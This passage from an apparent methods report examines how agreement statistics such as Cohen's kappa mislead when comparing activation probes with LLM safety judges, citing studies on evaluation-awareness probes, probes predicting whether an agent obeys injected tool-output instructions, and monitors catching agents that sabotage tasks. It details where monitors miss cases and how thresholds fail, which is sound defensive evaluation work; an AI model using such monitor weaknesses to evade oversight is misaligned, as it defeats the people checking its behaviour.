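An audit in 2026 produced results similar to the 0/5/5/990 table. It examined a probe that was supposed to detect whether a language model believes someone is monitoring it, and two LLM judges scored the model's outputs for the behaviour in question. The judges agreed on about 99% of the outputs, nearly always that the behaviour was absent, but their kappa was zero. Someone who saw only the kappa might have concluded that the judges could not agree and discarded their labels.

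The kappa of zero described those judges poorly, but the 99% raw agreement doesn't show that they can recognise the behaviour. Two judges that were unable to recognise it would have produced the same figure. Almost none of the outputs were positive, so the data could not show whether the judges would agree on one. Testing that requires outputs that do show the behaviour, whichever agreement measure is used. The auditor's fix was to read kappa next to raw agreement and the class balance, which prevents the misreading but leaves the judges untested on positives.

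Kappa can also be zero by construction. If one evaluator never flags a case, Po and Pe both equal the share of cases that the other one passes, so κ = 0 as long as the other flags at least one. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.000 for subsets in which one of two annotators gave every item the same label. If both evaluators give every case the same label, Pe = 1 and the formula becomes 0/0. If software prints 0 or 1 in that case, the value is the software's convention and doesn't follow from the formula. *Whose Safety?* (2026), in which two language models label research papers, leaves kappa undefined for one such group.

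Kappa can fail to reflect large differences in agreement when nearly all items fall in one class. In *Code as a Weapon* (2026), five judges sorted prompts from several collections into requests for code and requests for knowledge. In four collections, the majority vote labeled nearly every prompt a request for code, and the paper treats kappa as uninformative for all four. But mean raw agreement was 0.989 on one of them and 0.850 on another, so the judges disagreed far more often on the second.

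Some authors dismiss low kappas on skewed data as artefacts. *The Stability Trap* (2026) had LLM judges check repeatedly, over 90 runs, whether answers followed instructions. Pooled agreement was 99.80%, but Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two sets of verdicts, was only 0.523. The paper attributes the low value to the skewed distribution rather than to real disagreement. But if both figures describe the same pool of verdicts, they imply that the rarer verdict made up about 0.2% of the total, and that when one run produced it, another run of the same judge repeated it only about 52% of the time. If the rare verdict is the one that matters, as it usually is in safety work, this is a real instability that the pooled agreement figure doesn't show.

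### The alternatives and what each one hides

After describing the paradoxes, Cicchetti and Feinstein proposed reporting positive agreement for the flagged cases and negative agreement for the rest, instead of a single number.

positive agreement = 2a / (2a + b + c)

negative agreement = 2d / (2d + b + c)

Positive agreement equals the probe's F1 score with the judge's verdicts as the reference, and it stays the same if the probe and judge are swapped. If both flag 60 items, each alone flags another 40, and neither flags the remaining 860, positive agreement is 120/200 = 0.60 and negative agreement is 1,720/1,800 ≈ 0.96.

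Byrt and colleagues proposed a prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa, or PABAK:

PABAK = 2Po − 1

The adjustment replaces a and d with their average, replaces b and c with theirs, and recalculates kappa. The table 60/40/40/860 becomes 460/40/40/460, which gives a kappa of 0.84.

The most popular substitute in recent work with LLM judges is AC1, which Gwet set out in *Computing inter‐rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (2008). It has the same form as kappa but a different chance term. With q for the average of the two flag rates,

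Pe(AC1) = 2q(1 − q)

AC1 = (Po − Pe(AC1)) / (1 − Pe(AC1))

For 60/40/40/860, q is 0.1, the chance term is 0.18, and AC1 = 0.74 / 0.82 = 0.90.

The table below adds a fourth example, 10/90/90/810, in which each evaluator flags 10% of the cases and their verdicts are statistically independent.

| Measure | 460/40/40/460 | 60/40/40/860 | 0/5/5/990 | 10/90/90/810 (unrelated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
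| Cohen's kappa | 0.84 | 0.56 | −0.005 | 0 |
| Positive agreement | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Negative agreement | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.995 | 0.90 |
| PABAK | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.64 |
| AC1 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.78 |

AC1 is hardest to defend in the last column, where two unrelated evaluators score 0.78 because the chance term shrinks as flags become rarer. When the flag rates are equal, Gwet's 2q(1 − q) is exactly the rate at which unrelated evaluators would *disagree*, so AC1 and kappa move in opposite directions as the labels become more skewed. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites Vach and Gerke for the objection that AC1 can't simply replace kappa, since it changes the model of chance instead of repairing the estimate. The paper also points out that "chance agreement" is never observed, but always follows from an assumption about how evaluators would behave if they weren't really agreeing.

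A high AC1 on skewed labels is therefore weak evidence of reliability. *Move Fast and Mend Things* cites its high AC1 and raw agreement as signs of consistently strong reliability between its annotators. That may well be correct, but if the labels are skewed enough, annotators who guessed each label about as often as it occurs would also score high on both measures.

PABAK loses even more information. It is raw agreement rescaled, so it has the same value for 460/40/40/460 and 60/40/40/860. Negative agreement is near 1 whenever flags are rare. Positive agreement is the most useful of these measures for safety classifiers, but it doesn't correct for chance, so two evaluators that each flagged 90% of cases at random would score 0.90. It also ignores how many cases both evaluators passed.

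Shankar and Bangdiwala prefer another measure, the B-statistic, which Bangdiwala himself introduced:

B = (a² + d²) / [(a + b)(a + c) + (c + d)(b + d)]

They found B more stable than kappa under both paradoxes. But B, too, stays high when the evaluators are unrelated, at 0.80 compared with 0.91 for the 60/40/40/860 table.

None of these measures can replace the table, but kappa and positive agreement are the most informative pair when flags are rare. Kappa is zero when the evaluators' labels are unrelated, and positive agreement measures how much their flags overlap.

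### "Moderate" and "substantial"

Papers often describe kappa values with words. On the usual scale, which comes from Landis and Koch (1977) and is quoted in *Whose Safety?*, 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" and anything above 0.80 is "almost perfect". Landis and Koch called these divisions arbitrary, and papers don't always use the same labels. *AdversaBench* (2026), a study in which several LLM judges check for failures, calls 0.6 to 0.8 "moderate".

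The base-rate effect makes the verbal labels less reliable than the inconsistency does. The probe that flags 92% of the judge's positives and 8% of its negatives is in "almost perfect" agreement with the judge on a balanced test set, but only "substantial" agreement when the judge flags 10% of cases. When the judge flags 1%, kappa is 0.17, far below "moderate", even though the probe still flags the same shares of the judge's positives and negatives. Applying the scale to AC1 is worse, because two evaluators that flag cases at random can be in "substantial" agreement.

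The verbal labels for kappa values also don't reflect how the verdicts will be used. A kappa of 0.56 may be high enough for a first filter if everything it flags gets another check. It may be far too low if a single verdict blocks a user, and in that case the direction of the disagreements matters more than the label.

### Putting an interval on kappa

A kappa from a sample is an estimate, and with rare flags it can be a very uncertain one. The bootstrap is a simple way to measure the uncertainty:

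1. List the N cases, each with its pair of verdicts.
2. Draw N cases from the list at random, returning each case before the next draw, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
3. Calculate kappa for the new sample.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a few thousand times and sort the results. The values at the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are the ends of a 95% interval.

*Whose Safety?* uses 2,000 resamples, drawn separately within each stratum (each group the study sampled from). Resampling should mirror how the cases were collected. If a test set has ten responses to each prompt, for example, the resampling should draw whole prompts with all their responses, because responses to the same prompt aren't independent.

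The 95% interval for kappa is roughly 0.81 to 0.87 for 460/40/40/460. For 60/40/40/860 it is roughly 0.47 to 0.64, more than twice as wide, although both tables have 1,000 cases and 80 disagreements. These intervals come from the standard large-sample formula, and a bootstrap should give similar results at these counts. The wider interval covers most of the "moderate" band and just reaches into "substantial". Erdmann and colleagues explain that when classes are very uneven, small changes in the cell counts produce large changes in kappa, so its standard error is typically large.

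The bootstrap fails for 0/5/5/990. Because no case was flagged by both evaluators, no resample can contain one, and every resampled kappa is zero or slightly negative. The resulting interval is less than 0.01 wide, which makes the estimate look precise. But if both evaluators had flagged just one of the 990 unflagged cases, giving 1/5/5/989, kappa would have been 0.16. When either a (the number of cases both evaluators flagged) or the number of disagreements is in single digits, the counts are a better guide to the uncertainty than an interval calculated from them.

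### What to report

*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) gives exact percentage agreement next to its chance-corrected measures, so that readers can tell inconsistent judging from the effects of a dominant label. Raw agreement alone can't distinguish the two, as the judges in the probe audit showed. A report needs at least the full table, both flag rates, and kappa with its interval. It should also explain how the cases were sampled, because kappa applies only to that mixture.

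For the probe and judge from the opening section, such a report takes two lines. Both flagged 40 cases, only the probe flagged 95, only the judge flagged 10, and neither flagged 855. The probe's flag rate was 13.5% and the judge's was 5%, and kappa was 0.39, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.30 to 0.48. From the four counts, a reader can calculate that positive agreement is 0.43, that kappa could not have exceeded 0.50 at those flag rates, and that more than 90% of the disagreements were flagged by the probe alone.

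## Why a probe can have a high AUC and still agree poorly with the judge

If a probe has an AUC of 0.95 with a judge's verdicts as the reference labels, a random case that the judge flags gets a higher probe score than a random case that it clears 95% of the time. But if the judge flags only one case in a hundred, the same scores can easily give the probe a kappa of just 0.11 with the judge.

### From AUC to kappa

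Assume that the probe's raw scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 among the cases the judge clears, and another with mean d among the cases it flags, both with a standard deviation of 1. The difference between a random flagged case and a random cleared one then has mean d and standard deviation √2. AUC is the chance that this difference is positive:

AUC = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. An AUC of 0.95 requires d/√2 = 1.645, so d = 2.33. The averages of the two groups are 2.33 standard deviations apart, but the tails still overlap.

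Now put the threshold midway between the averages, at 1.16. The probe flags Φ(1.16) = 88% of the judge's positives and 12% of its negatives. With π for the judge's flag rate and p for the probe's, the formula for kappa (agreement beyond chance) can be rewritten as

κ = 2π(1 − π)(TPR − FPR) / [p(1 − π) + π(1 − p)]

AUC is 0.95 in every row of this table:

| Judge's flag rate | Probe's flag rate, threshold midway | Kappa, threshold midway | Best kappa at any threshold |
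|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 10% | 19.8% | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| 1% | 13.0% | 0.11 | 0.42 |
| 0.1% | 12.3% | 0.01 | 0.20 |

In the 1% row, the judge flags 1,000 of every 100,000 conversations. The probe flags about 880 of these, along with about 12,100 that the judge clears. AUC compares one positive with one negative at a time, so it does not reflect the 99-to-1 ratio of negatives to positives.

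The base-rate effect also appears in real safety data. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) compares the verdicts of one LLM judge, GPT-5-Nano, with human labels on two datasets. Raw agreement was slightly higher on WildGuardMix (0.930) than on PKU-SafeRLHF (0.919), but kappa was lower (0.766 versus 0.838). Solving for chance agreement gives 0.70 on WildGuardMix and 0.50 on PKU-SafeRLHF. If the judge and the humans flagged similar shares, about 18% of the WildGuardMix cases were unsafe, compared with about half of the PKU-SafeRLHF cases.

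Real probe scores don't always follow two normal curves. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested a probe for high-stakes inputs that had an AUC of 0.945 and caught 50% of the positives at an FPR of 1.0%, close to the 47% that the normal model predicts. Another probe, which predicted whether a model would refuse a request, had an AUC of 0.934 and caught 72% of the positives at an FPR of 1.8%, where the normal model predicts only 52%. The kappas in the table therefore show roughly how large the effect is, and a probe that separates the top of its ranking unusually well will have a higher kappa than the table gives.

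### What a better threshold can recover

At a 1% base rate, the midway threshold is a poor choice. The probe flags 13% of cases and the judge flags 1%, so kappa can't exceed 0.13 even if the probe ranks the cases perfectly. Raising the threshold from 1.16 to about 2.6 increases kappa to 0.42, its maximum for this probe. At that threshold, the probe catches 400 of the judge's 1,000 positives and flags about 490 other cases.

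Changing the threshold can therefore raise kappa from 0.11 to 0.42. The remaining gap between 0.42 and 1 is due to the probe's ranking, because even its highest-scoring cases include both ones the judge flags and ones it clears. Under the same normal model, a kappa of 0.8 at a 1% base rate would require an AUC of about 0.996.

Nobody is obliged to choose the threshold that maximises kappa, and there can be good reasons not to. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, applied five threshold rules to one set of synthetic scores in which 10% of the cases were positive. They counted a missed positive as 20 times as costly as a false alarm. Three of the rules are enough to show the problem (the kappas follow from the paper's TPRs and FPRs):

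| Rule for choosing the threshold | TPR | FPR | Kappa | Cost per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest F1 | 0.78 | 0.037 | 0.71 | 473.5 |
| Fixed at 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.060 | 0.66 | 414.0 |
| TPR of at least 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.193 | 0.43 | 274.0 |

The rule with the highest kappa is also the worst for the operator in this example, because kappa weights misses and false alarms equally and the operator does not. So a probe used as a first filter may agree poorly with the judge because someone deliberately set it to flag too much.

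### Two accurate evaluators that make different mistakes

The calculation so far has treated the judge's labels as correct. Suppose instead that the probe and the judge both make mistakes. Out of 1,000 cases, 100 are actually unsafe. Each evaluator flags 90% of the unsafe cases and 10% of the safe ones, and their errors are independent.

Of the 100 unsafe cases, both flag 81, each flags another 9 alone, and both miss 1. Of the 900 safe cases, both wrongly flag 9, each wrongly flags another 81 alone, and both clear 729. Added together:

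| | Judge flags | Judge does not flag |
|---|---|---|
| Probe flags | 90 | 90 |
| Probe does not flag | 90 | 730 |

Raw agreement between the probe and the judge is 0.82 and chance agreement is 0.705, which gives a kappa of 0.39. Each has a kappa of 0.59 with the truth, so each agrees more with the truth than with the other. Both flag 18% of cases, so none of their disagreement comes from one flagging more than the other. Kappa also depends on the base rate. With the same error rates, kappa between the two would be 0.64 if half the cases were unsafe and 0.07 if 1% were.

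How to interpret a probe's AUC depends on which labels it was measured against. Suppose the probe in this example has an AUC of 0.95 against the truth. Its AUC against the judge's verdicts would be only about 0.72, because half of the judge's flags are false alarms and the probe ranks those no higher than other safe cases. A high AUC against the judge's verdicts therefore rules out a large amount of independent error, so a low kappa must come mainly from the threshold and the base rate. When the high AUC is against human labels, independent error could also explain the low kappa.

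Independence of errors is an assumption, though there is some evidence for it. *Activation Monitoring* (Patel and Wang, 2024) found that the errors of probes were uncorrelated with those of text classifiers. This may not hold for a probe and a judge, because a probe trained on the judge's labels could well inherit some of its mistakes. If two evaluators made exactly the same mistakes, their kappa with each other would be 1, but both would still be wrong about one case in ten.

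### How many cases, and which ones

Two evaluators can disagree because one flags more cases than the other, or because they pick different cases. A simple identity separates the two:

total disagreement = difference in flag rates + 2 × the smaller one-sided disagreement

If b is the share of cases that only the probe flags and c is the share that only the judge flags, then the two disagree on b + c of the cases, and their flag rates differ by |b − c|. The disagreement beyond that difference is twice the smaller of b and c. In the example from the opening section, the probe alone flagged 95 prompts and the judge alone flagged 10. The unequal flag rates made 85 of these 105 disagreements unavoidable, which leaves 20 others.

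*Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient* (Lin, 2026) uses this identity in a clinical study without probes. Lin built 880 raters from 11 open language models by varying the instructions, the answer format, the part of the conversation shown and how answers were turned into a score. Each rater scored 189 interviews on the PHQ-8, a depression questionnaire on which 10 or more points counts as a positive screen. The participants had also filled in the questionnaire themselves, and 30% screened positive.

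Two raters with nearly the same AUC can flag very different numbers of people. A typical version of Qwen2.5 7B had an AUC of 0.81, and a typical version of Mistral 7B had 0.80. Out of 100 people, 30 of whom screened positive, the Qwen rater would flag 24 and miss 14 of the 30 positives, while the Mistral rater would flag 80 and miss 1. At those flag rates, kappa between the two raters can't be higher than 0.15.

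Of the 880 raters, 540 had an AUC of at least 0.70. On average, two of these chosen at random disagreed on 40% of participants, and differences in how many people they flagged accounted for 38 of those 40 percentage points. The share of people a rater flagged depended almost entirely on its offset, the average number of points by which it rated people too high. Near the middle of the range, an offset one point higher meant 13 more people flagged per 100. Trivial changes could shift the offset. When Lin reversed the answer letters, so that A stood for "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", the share flagged moved by a median of 21 percentage points, and in one case by 85.

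The remaining 2.3 points understate how much the raters would disagree if they flagged equal numbers. When one rater flags 80 people in 100, a stricter rater has little room to flag anyone else, so large differences in ranking stay hidden. Lin tested this by having each rater select the same number of its highest scorers, matching the share who screened positive. Pairs of raters still disagreed on 18% of participants, and about 30% of each rater's selections were missing from the other's, which implies an average kappa of 0.57. When each rater selected only its top tenth, disagreement fell to 9%, but 46% of each rater's selections were missing from the other's and the implied kappa was about 0.5.

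The normal model behaves in the same way. At a 1% base rate and the midway threshold, unequal flag rates account for 98% of the disagreement between the probe and the judge, and the remaining 2% is only about 240 cases in 100,000. Changing the threshold to make the flag rates equal increases this remainder to about 1,150 cases. The identity correctly describes a given set of verdicts, but it doesn't predict how much disagreement a new threshold would leave.

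Lin's selections also let us check the independent-errors example. With equal numbers selected, a rater disagreed with the questionnaire on 24% of participants, while two raters disagreed with each other on only 18%. If the raters' errors had been independent, two raters would have disagreed on roughly 34%. So these raters, all language models reading the same interviews, shared many of their mistakes.

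Lin used the questionnaire results of 40 participants to select the raters that ranked people well and to reset each rater's threshold so that it flagged the right share of people. On the other participants, accuracy rose from 61% to 75%, and the share of people about whom two raters gave opposite decisions fell from 40% to 20%. Using 80 participants' results instead of 40 made no further difference. Some disagreement remained because moving a rater's threshold does not change its ranking.

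Lower disagreement sometimes came with more missed positives. Another recalibration method, linear regression, reduced disagreement to 16%, but the median rater then caught only 42% of the people who screened positive. A rule that kept at least 80% of the labelled positives caught 78% of the positives in the held-out group, with 27% disagreement.

Lin's study has limits as evidence about safety classifiers. Lin added the recalibration and equal-selection analyses after seeing the main results and treats them as exploratory. The models had at most 21 billion parameters and answered without reasoning first, so frontier models may differ less from one another. The 30% base rate also produces a much higher kappa than live traffic would.

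Safety evaluators can also agree on overall trends while flagging different responses. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), a test of models that answer using retrieved documents, the guard models Llama Guard and WildGuard had a kappa of 0.66. The other two pairs of LLM safety evaluators had kappas of 0.47 and 0.48. The evaluators showed generally consistent trends when averaged over many responses, but each was more sensitive to certain kinds of harm. A single new threshold can't remove this difference because it moves the verdicts on every kind of harm in the same direction.

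### Thresholds that do not carry over

Resetting a threshold helps only if the new threshold still works on the next batch of cases. Lin applied some of the earlier corrections to 86 new interviews, in which 34% of the participants screened positive. Subtracting each rater's old offset lowered the median share flagged from 51% to 23%, which was too far. The thresholds that had matched the share of positives in the first set came closer, at 37%.

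Gao examined this problem for probes and found, in one test, a gap between AUC and kappa about as large as it can get. The test used AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in the tool outputs an AI agent reads. The agent, Qwen2.5-7B, attempted each case ten times. The probe used the model's activations just after the tool's output arrived to predict whether the agent would carry out the instruction. The reference label was what the agent then did, so no judge was involved.

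A probe on the average activations had an AUC of 0.922. Gao had fixed its threshold in advance, on separate cases, to keep false alarms below 5%. On the test cases the probe flagged nothing, so it missed all 38 positives, and its kappa with the reference labels would have been zero.

The AUC and the catch rate don't count quite the same thing, and that explains part of the contrast. Gao calculated this AUC over single attempts, whereas the alarm budget applied to whole cases, and a case used up budget if any of its safe attempts set off the alarm. If each safe attempt has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one in ten attempts is

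1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40

To keep false alarms at 5% per case, the threshold must be much higher than one set for 5% per attempt. Ten attempts per case is a stress test, and Gao doesn't present it as an estimate for a system that tries each task once.

The thresholds meant to allow 10% false alarms failed in the opposite direction and produced too many. Gao's main probe, which uses the last token's activations, set off false alarms in 14 of 75 cases with a safe attempt (18.7%). A monitor that combined the probe with text features did so in 15 (20.0%). If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the probability of 14 or more false alarms would have been about 0.2%, so the test tasks evidently differed from the calibration tasks in a way that affected the scores.

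Gao decided beforehand that the test needed at least 40 positive cases, but it ended up with 38, so the paper labels the support insufficient. Still, none of the 38 were caught, which puts the upper end of a 95% interval for the true catch rate at about 9%. A more serious limitation is that the test covers only one attack, one model and four groups of tasks.

Setting a strict threshold safely also takes more data than one might expect. Suppose that 5% of all negatives score above some threshold. The chance that n independent negatives all fall below it is 0.95ⁿ, which first drops under 5% at n = 59. So with fewer than 59 negatives, even a threshold at the highest score among them can't be certified, with 95% confidence, to keep false alarms under 5%. In general,

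n ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − maximum FPR)

Calibrating a threshold to a 1% limit on the false-positive rate takes 299 negatives, and a 0.1% limit takes 2,995. These negatives must be independent, so several attempts at one task don't count separately. In a test with a browser agent, Gao's probe had an AUC of 0.874 but only 23 independent negatives for calibration. No threshold qualified for either the 5% or the 10% limit, so the monitor abstained.

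Certifying that a probe stays within a false positive limit also makes it miss more positives. For the high-stakes inputs, Gao had 69 negatives and had to set the threshold for a 5% false positive rate (FPR) at the highest score among them. The actual FPR was 1%, and the probe caught half of the positives. A lower threshold would have caught more and stayed within the 5% limit, but 69 negatives were too few to certify it.

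Choosing a probe by its AUC can make the verdicts worse. Gao retrained the refusal probe to concentrate on the part of the ROC curve below an FPR of 10%. Its AUC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% FPR setting it caught more refusals (81% instead of 78%) with fewer false alarms (6.7% instead of 8.7%). Gao had already seen the test results by then, and a similar attempt at the 5% setting lowered the catch rate from 72% to 57%. The result therefore shows that a probe with a lower AUC can give better verdicts, but not that this retraining reliably produces one. Adding activations to a text-based monitor still raised the catch rate at the 5% setting, by 26 percentage points on the high-stakes data and 11 on the refusal data, so Gao does not conclude that probes are useless.

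### What published comparisons report

No published study appears to give Cohen's kappa between an activation probe and a prompted LLM judge on the same safety cases. Comparisons report AUC, or TPR at a fixed FPR, against reference labels. If those labels came from a judge, however, a reader can often work out the kappa. McKenzie and colleagues scored their probes against labels from GPT-4o on balanced test sets, and on a balanced set the formula above reduces to

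κ = TPR − FPR

If GPT-4o flagged half the cases in a set, a probe that caught 43% of them at a false positive rate of 1% would have a kappa of 0.42 with GPT-4o. If GPT-4o flagged only 1% of cases and the probe's rates stayed the same, kappa would be about 0.35.

When the labels don't come from the judge, the published numbers only set limits on how often the probe and judge disagree. *Telling FIBS* (2026) compares probes with an LLM monitor, Kimi K3, at catching AI agents that sabotage their tasks. At a false positive rate of 1%, one probe on a large Qwen model flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the sabotage began than Kimi K3 did, so the two must have disagreed on at least that share of those steps. The true share could be much higher if Kimi K3 flagged many steps that the probe did not.

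The closest study to a direct comparison is about evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) trained probes on six open models to separate test prompts from ordinary user prompts. The best layer of each model gave an AUC above 0.7. The paper also had GPT-5.4 rate each model's output from 0 to 3 for how clearly it showed awareness of being tested. The rank correlation between the probe's scores and the judge's ratings was below 0.19 in absolute value for every model and layer.

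The high AUC and what looks like very poor agreement come from different tasks. The AUC measures how well the probe separates test prompts from ordinary ones, whereas Heidari and colleagues calculated the correlation on test prompts only. The probe also measured what the model represented internally, while the judge assessed what the model wrote.

Rare positives limit this correlation much as they limit kappa. The judge gave a rating of 0 to at least 93.9% of every model's outputs. If a share π of the outputs gets a positive rating, and nearly all of those ratings are the same, the rank correlation is approximately

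ρ = (2 × AUC − 1) × √(3π(1 − π))

where AUC is now the probe's AUC against the judge. For Nemotron3-49B, π was 0.17%, so counting each output separately, even a perfect ranking would give a correlation of only 0.07. For Qwen3-32B, π was 5.3%, and the observed peak of 0.188 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.74. That is less dismal than the raw correlation, but it is the best of many layers, and random directions in the same model's activations reached 0.134. In four of the six models, the probe's peak was below the random one. The evidence for any link between the probe and the judge on individual prompts is therefore weak, whatever the ceiling on the correlation.

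## The reference label: how reliable the judge's own verdicts are

When a probe and a judge disagree about a case, at least one of them is wrong, and kappa doesn't show which. Studies that use the judge's verdicts as reference labels count every disagreement as an error by the probe, even when the judge is wrong.

### How a noisy judge caps agreement

Suppose 50 of 1,000 prompts are really unsafe. The judge flags 40 of them, along with 19 of the 950 safe prompts, which gives it a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 2%. A perfect probe would flag the 50 unsafe prompts and nothing else. Both would then flag 40 prompts, the probe alone would flag 10, the judge alone would flag 19, and neither would flag the other 931. Raw agreement is 0.971 and chance agreement is 0.897, so kappa is 0.72.

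A researcher who took the judge's verdicts as correct would conclude that this perfect probe misses 19 of 59 positives. If the probe scores every unsafe prompt 1 and every safe prompt 0, its AUC against the judge's verdicts is only 0.83.

If a probe's mistakes are unrelated to the judge's, its kappa with this judge can't exceed 0.72. This ceiling also depends on the base rate. For a judge with the same TPR and FPR, it would be 0.78 if half the prompts were unsafe, but 0.27 if only 0.5% were, because five out of six of the judge's flags would then be false alarms.

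To agree with the judge more than a perfect probe does, a probe must repeat some of the judge's mistakes. A probe that copied every verdict would have a kappa of 1 with the judge and 0.72 with the true labels, so a test that used the judge's labels would rank it above the perfect probe.

Calculating the ceiling for a real judge requires its error rates, and measuring those requires labels more accurate than its own. Without such labels, disagreement between two judges still gives a lower bound on their errors. If they disagree on 14% of cases, one of them is wrong in each of those cases, so their error rates add up to at least 14%.

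### Agreement among judges

In *Do Encoders Suffice?*, Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026) collected verdicts from seven evaluators on about 563,000 prompt-response pairs. The evaluators were five prompted judges and two guard models, Llama Guard 3 and Llama Guard 4. The responses came from 16 language models, and many of the prompts used tricks to get around a model's refusals.

Fleiss' kappa is the version for more than two evaluators. It has the same form as Cohen's, but Po is the share of pairs of verdicts on the same case that match, and Pe = q² + (1 − q)², where q is the share of all verdicts that are "unsafe". The seven evaluators had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.232.

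The judges' instructions seem to have mattered more than their underlying models. StrongReject and a general "Claude judge" both ran on Claude Haiku 4.5 and had a kappa of 0.033, while SorryBench and AILuminate ran on models from different companies and had a kappa of 0.668. Jeon and colleagues describe the disagreement as systematic, since StrongReject checks for compliance with the request and Llama Guard checks for harms on a fixed list. Agreement was lowest (0.095) on decomposition attacks, which split a harmful request into innocent-looking questions and then ask the model to combine the answers.

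Differences in definition also explain much of the disagreement in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, where the kappas between three guard models ranged from 0.47 to 0.66. Given the models' flag rates, those kappas mean that each pair disagreed on roughly 10% to 16% of responses. Their overall flag rates were fairly similar, but their flag rates for particular harms were not:

| Kind of harm | Llama Guard | ShieldGemma | WildGuard |
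|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and scams | 14.8% | 0.2% | 16.2% |
| Cyberattacks | 24.0% | 4.2% | 22.2% |
| Assault | 8.2% | 26.0% | 23.0% |
| Chemical weapons | 15.8% | 33.0% | 19.0% |
| All kinds | 14.1% | 16.9% | 19.6% |

ShieldGemma checked each response against four policies covering dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit content. None of them mentions fraud, so ShieldGemma may have applied its policies correctly and still missed nearly every scam. A probe trained on Llama Guard's labels would disagree with ShieldGemma about fraud no matter how well the probe worked.

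A majority vote among the three guard models doesn't remove the problem, because they missed some of the same unsafe responses. The benchmark's manual review covered responses that correctly answered a harmful question but that the vote had not marked unsafe. It found many that the guard models probably should have flagged, typically about historical events or nonviolent crimes.

*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* compares six prompted judges on responses written by GPT-4o-mini. It measures their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is interpreted much like Fleiss' kappa, with 1 meaning full agreement and 0 the agreement expected by chance. The judges answered several yes-or-no questions about each response, including whether it was safe. On that question, alpha was 0.60 for 56 English responses to requests involving violence and other overt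 harms. For 300 responses that gave advice in regulated fields such as finance or made decisions about people, it was −0.04, even though 74% of the verdicts matched. In five other languages, alpha ranged from 0.42 to 0.61 for the overt harms and was just below zero for the advice and decisions.

An alpha near zero can come from judges consistently applying different policies rather than answering at random. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked most of the regulated advice as unsafe, on the grounds that a language model shouldn't be giving it, while the other judges passed most of it. If one judge in six flags everything and the other five flag nothing, two thirds of the pairs of verdicts match, yet alpha is about −0.2.

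Policy differences can't explain all of the disagreement, though, because individual judges contradicted themselves. When the researchers reworded a response in ten ways without changing its content, Gemini 2.5 Flash's safety verdicts matched only 78% of the time. In one case it marked a Hindi translation as unsafe for lacking warnings but passed the English original, which lacked them too. A probe that correctly treated such versions alike could not match all of the judge's verdicts.

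Agreement was higher on narrower questions. When the judges had to say whether the model had refused an overtly harmful request, alpha was about 0.9 in every language. *RAG-Safety-Bench* found a similar pattern when it compared an LLM judge with humans. Kappa was at least 0.90 for whether a response matched a reference answer, and 0.71 to 0.73 for what kind of refusal it was, if any.

### Small classifiers trained on a vote

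Jeon and colleagues collected their seven sets of verdicts to train two small text classifiers, Ettin-150M and Ettin-400M, which have 150 million and 400 million parameters. The classifiers read text rather than a model's activations, so they are not probes. Like many probes, though, they learn from labels that language models supplied, here the majority vote of the seven evaluators.

The test set had 42,899 responses to prompts from two benchmarks that the training data did not include, JailbreakBench and AILuminate. The last column of the table covers a filtered subset, on which the evaluators largely agreed:

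| Evaluator | Type | TPR | Flag rate | F1, all cases | F1, filtered cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate | prompted judge | 0.79 | 5.1% | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| SorryBench | prompted judge | 0.89 | 7.3% | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| JailbreakBench | prompted judge | 0.51 | 3.1% | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| Ettin-150M | small text classifier | 0.58 | 4.8% | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Ettin-400M | small text classifier | 0.85 | 13.4% | 0.45 | 0.89 |
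| Llama Guard 4 | guard model | 0.34 | 3.5% | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Claude judge | prompted judge | 0.99 | 25.1% | 0.32 | 0.999 |
| Llama Guard 3 | guard model | 0.45 | 9.1% | 0.31 | 0.75 |
| StrongReject | prompted judge | 0.90 | 25.1% | 0.29 | 0.96 |

On all cases, both small classifiers beat two of the five prompted judges and both guard models, and they cost much less to run. On the same hardware, Ettin-150M processed up to 245 responses per second, compared with about 1.3 for Llama Guard 4. The two small classifiers had almost equal AUCs, 0.939 for Ettin-150M and 0.929 for Ettin-400M, but Ettin-400M flagged nearly three times as many responses and had a much lower F1.

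The reference labels give some reason to doubt the ranking of the evaluators. According to the paper, the labels describe the prompts, not the responses. A refusal of a harmful prompt would then count as a positive, and a judge that correctly marked it safe would be scored as wrong. The scores also imply that only 4.8% of the cases were positive, which is surprisingly few for two benchmarks built around harmful requests. Two of the top three judges also follow the official scoring methods of the benchmarks that supplied the test prompts, which may have helped them.

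### What filtering does to agreement

To get cleaner labels, Jeon and colleagues kept only the responses flagged by none of the seven evaluators or by at least five. This removed 45% of the training data and raised Fleiss' kappa from 0.232 to 0.805.

But a rule that discards disagreements will raise agreement even among evaluators with no skill. If seven judges each flag 30% of cases at random, their Fleiss' kappa is 0. The same rule would keep about 11% of those cases, mostly ones that no judge flagged, and Fleiss' kappa on them would be 0.62. The real evaluators surely had some skill, since the rule kept more than half of their cases. Still, the 0.805 describes only the cases the rule kept, and an evaluator in live use also has to judge the others.

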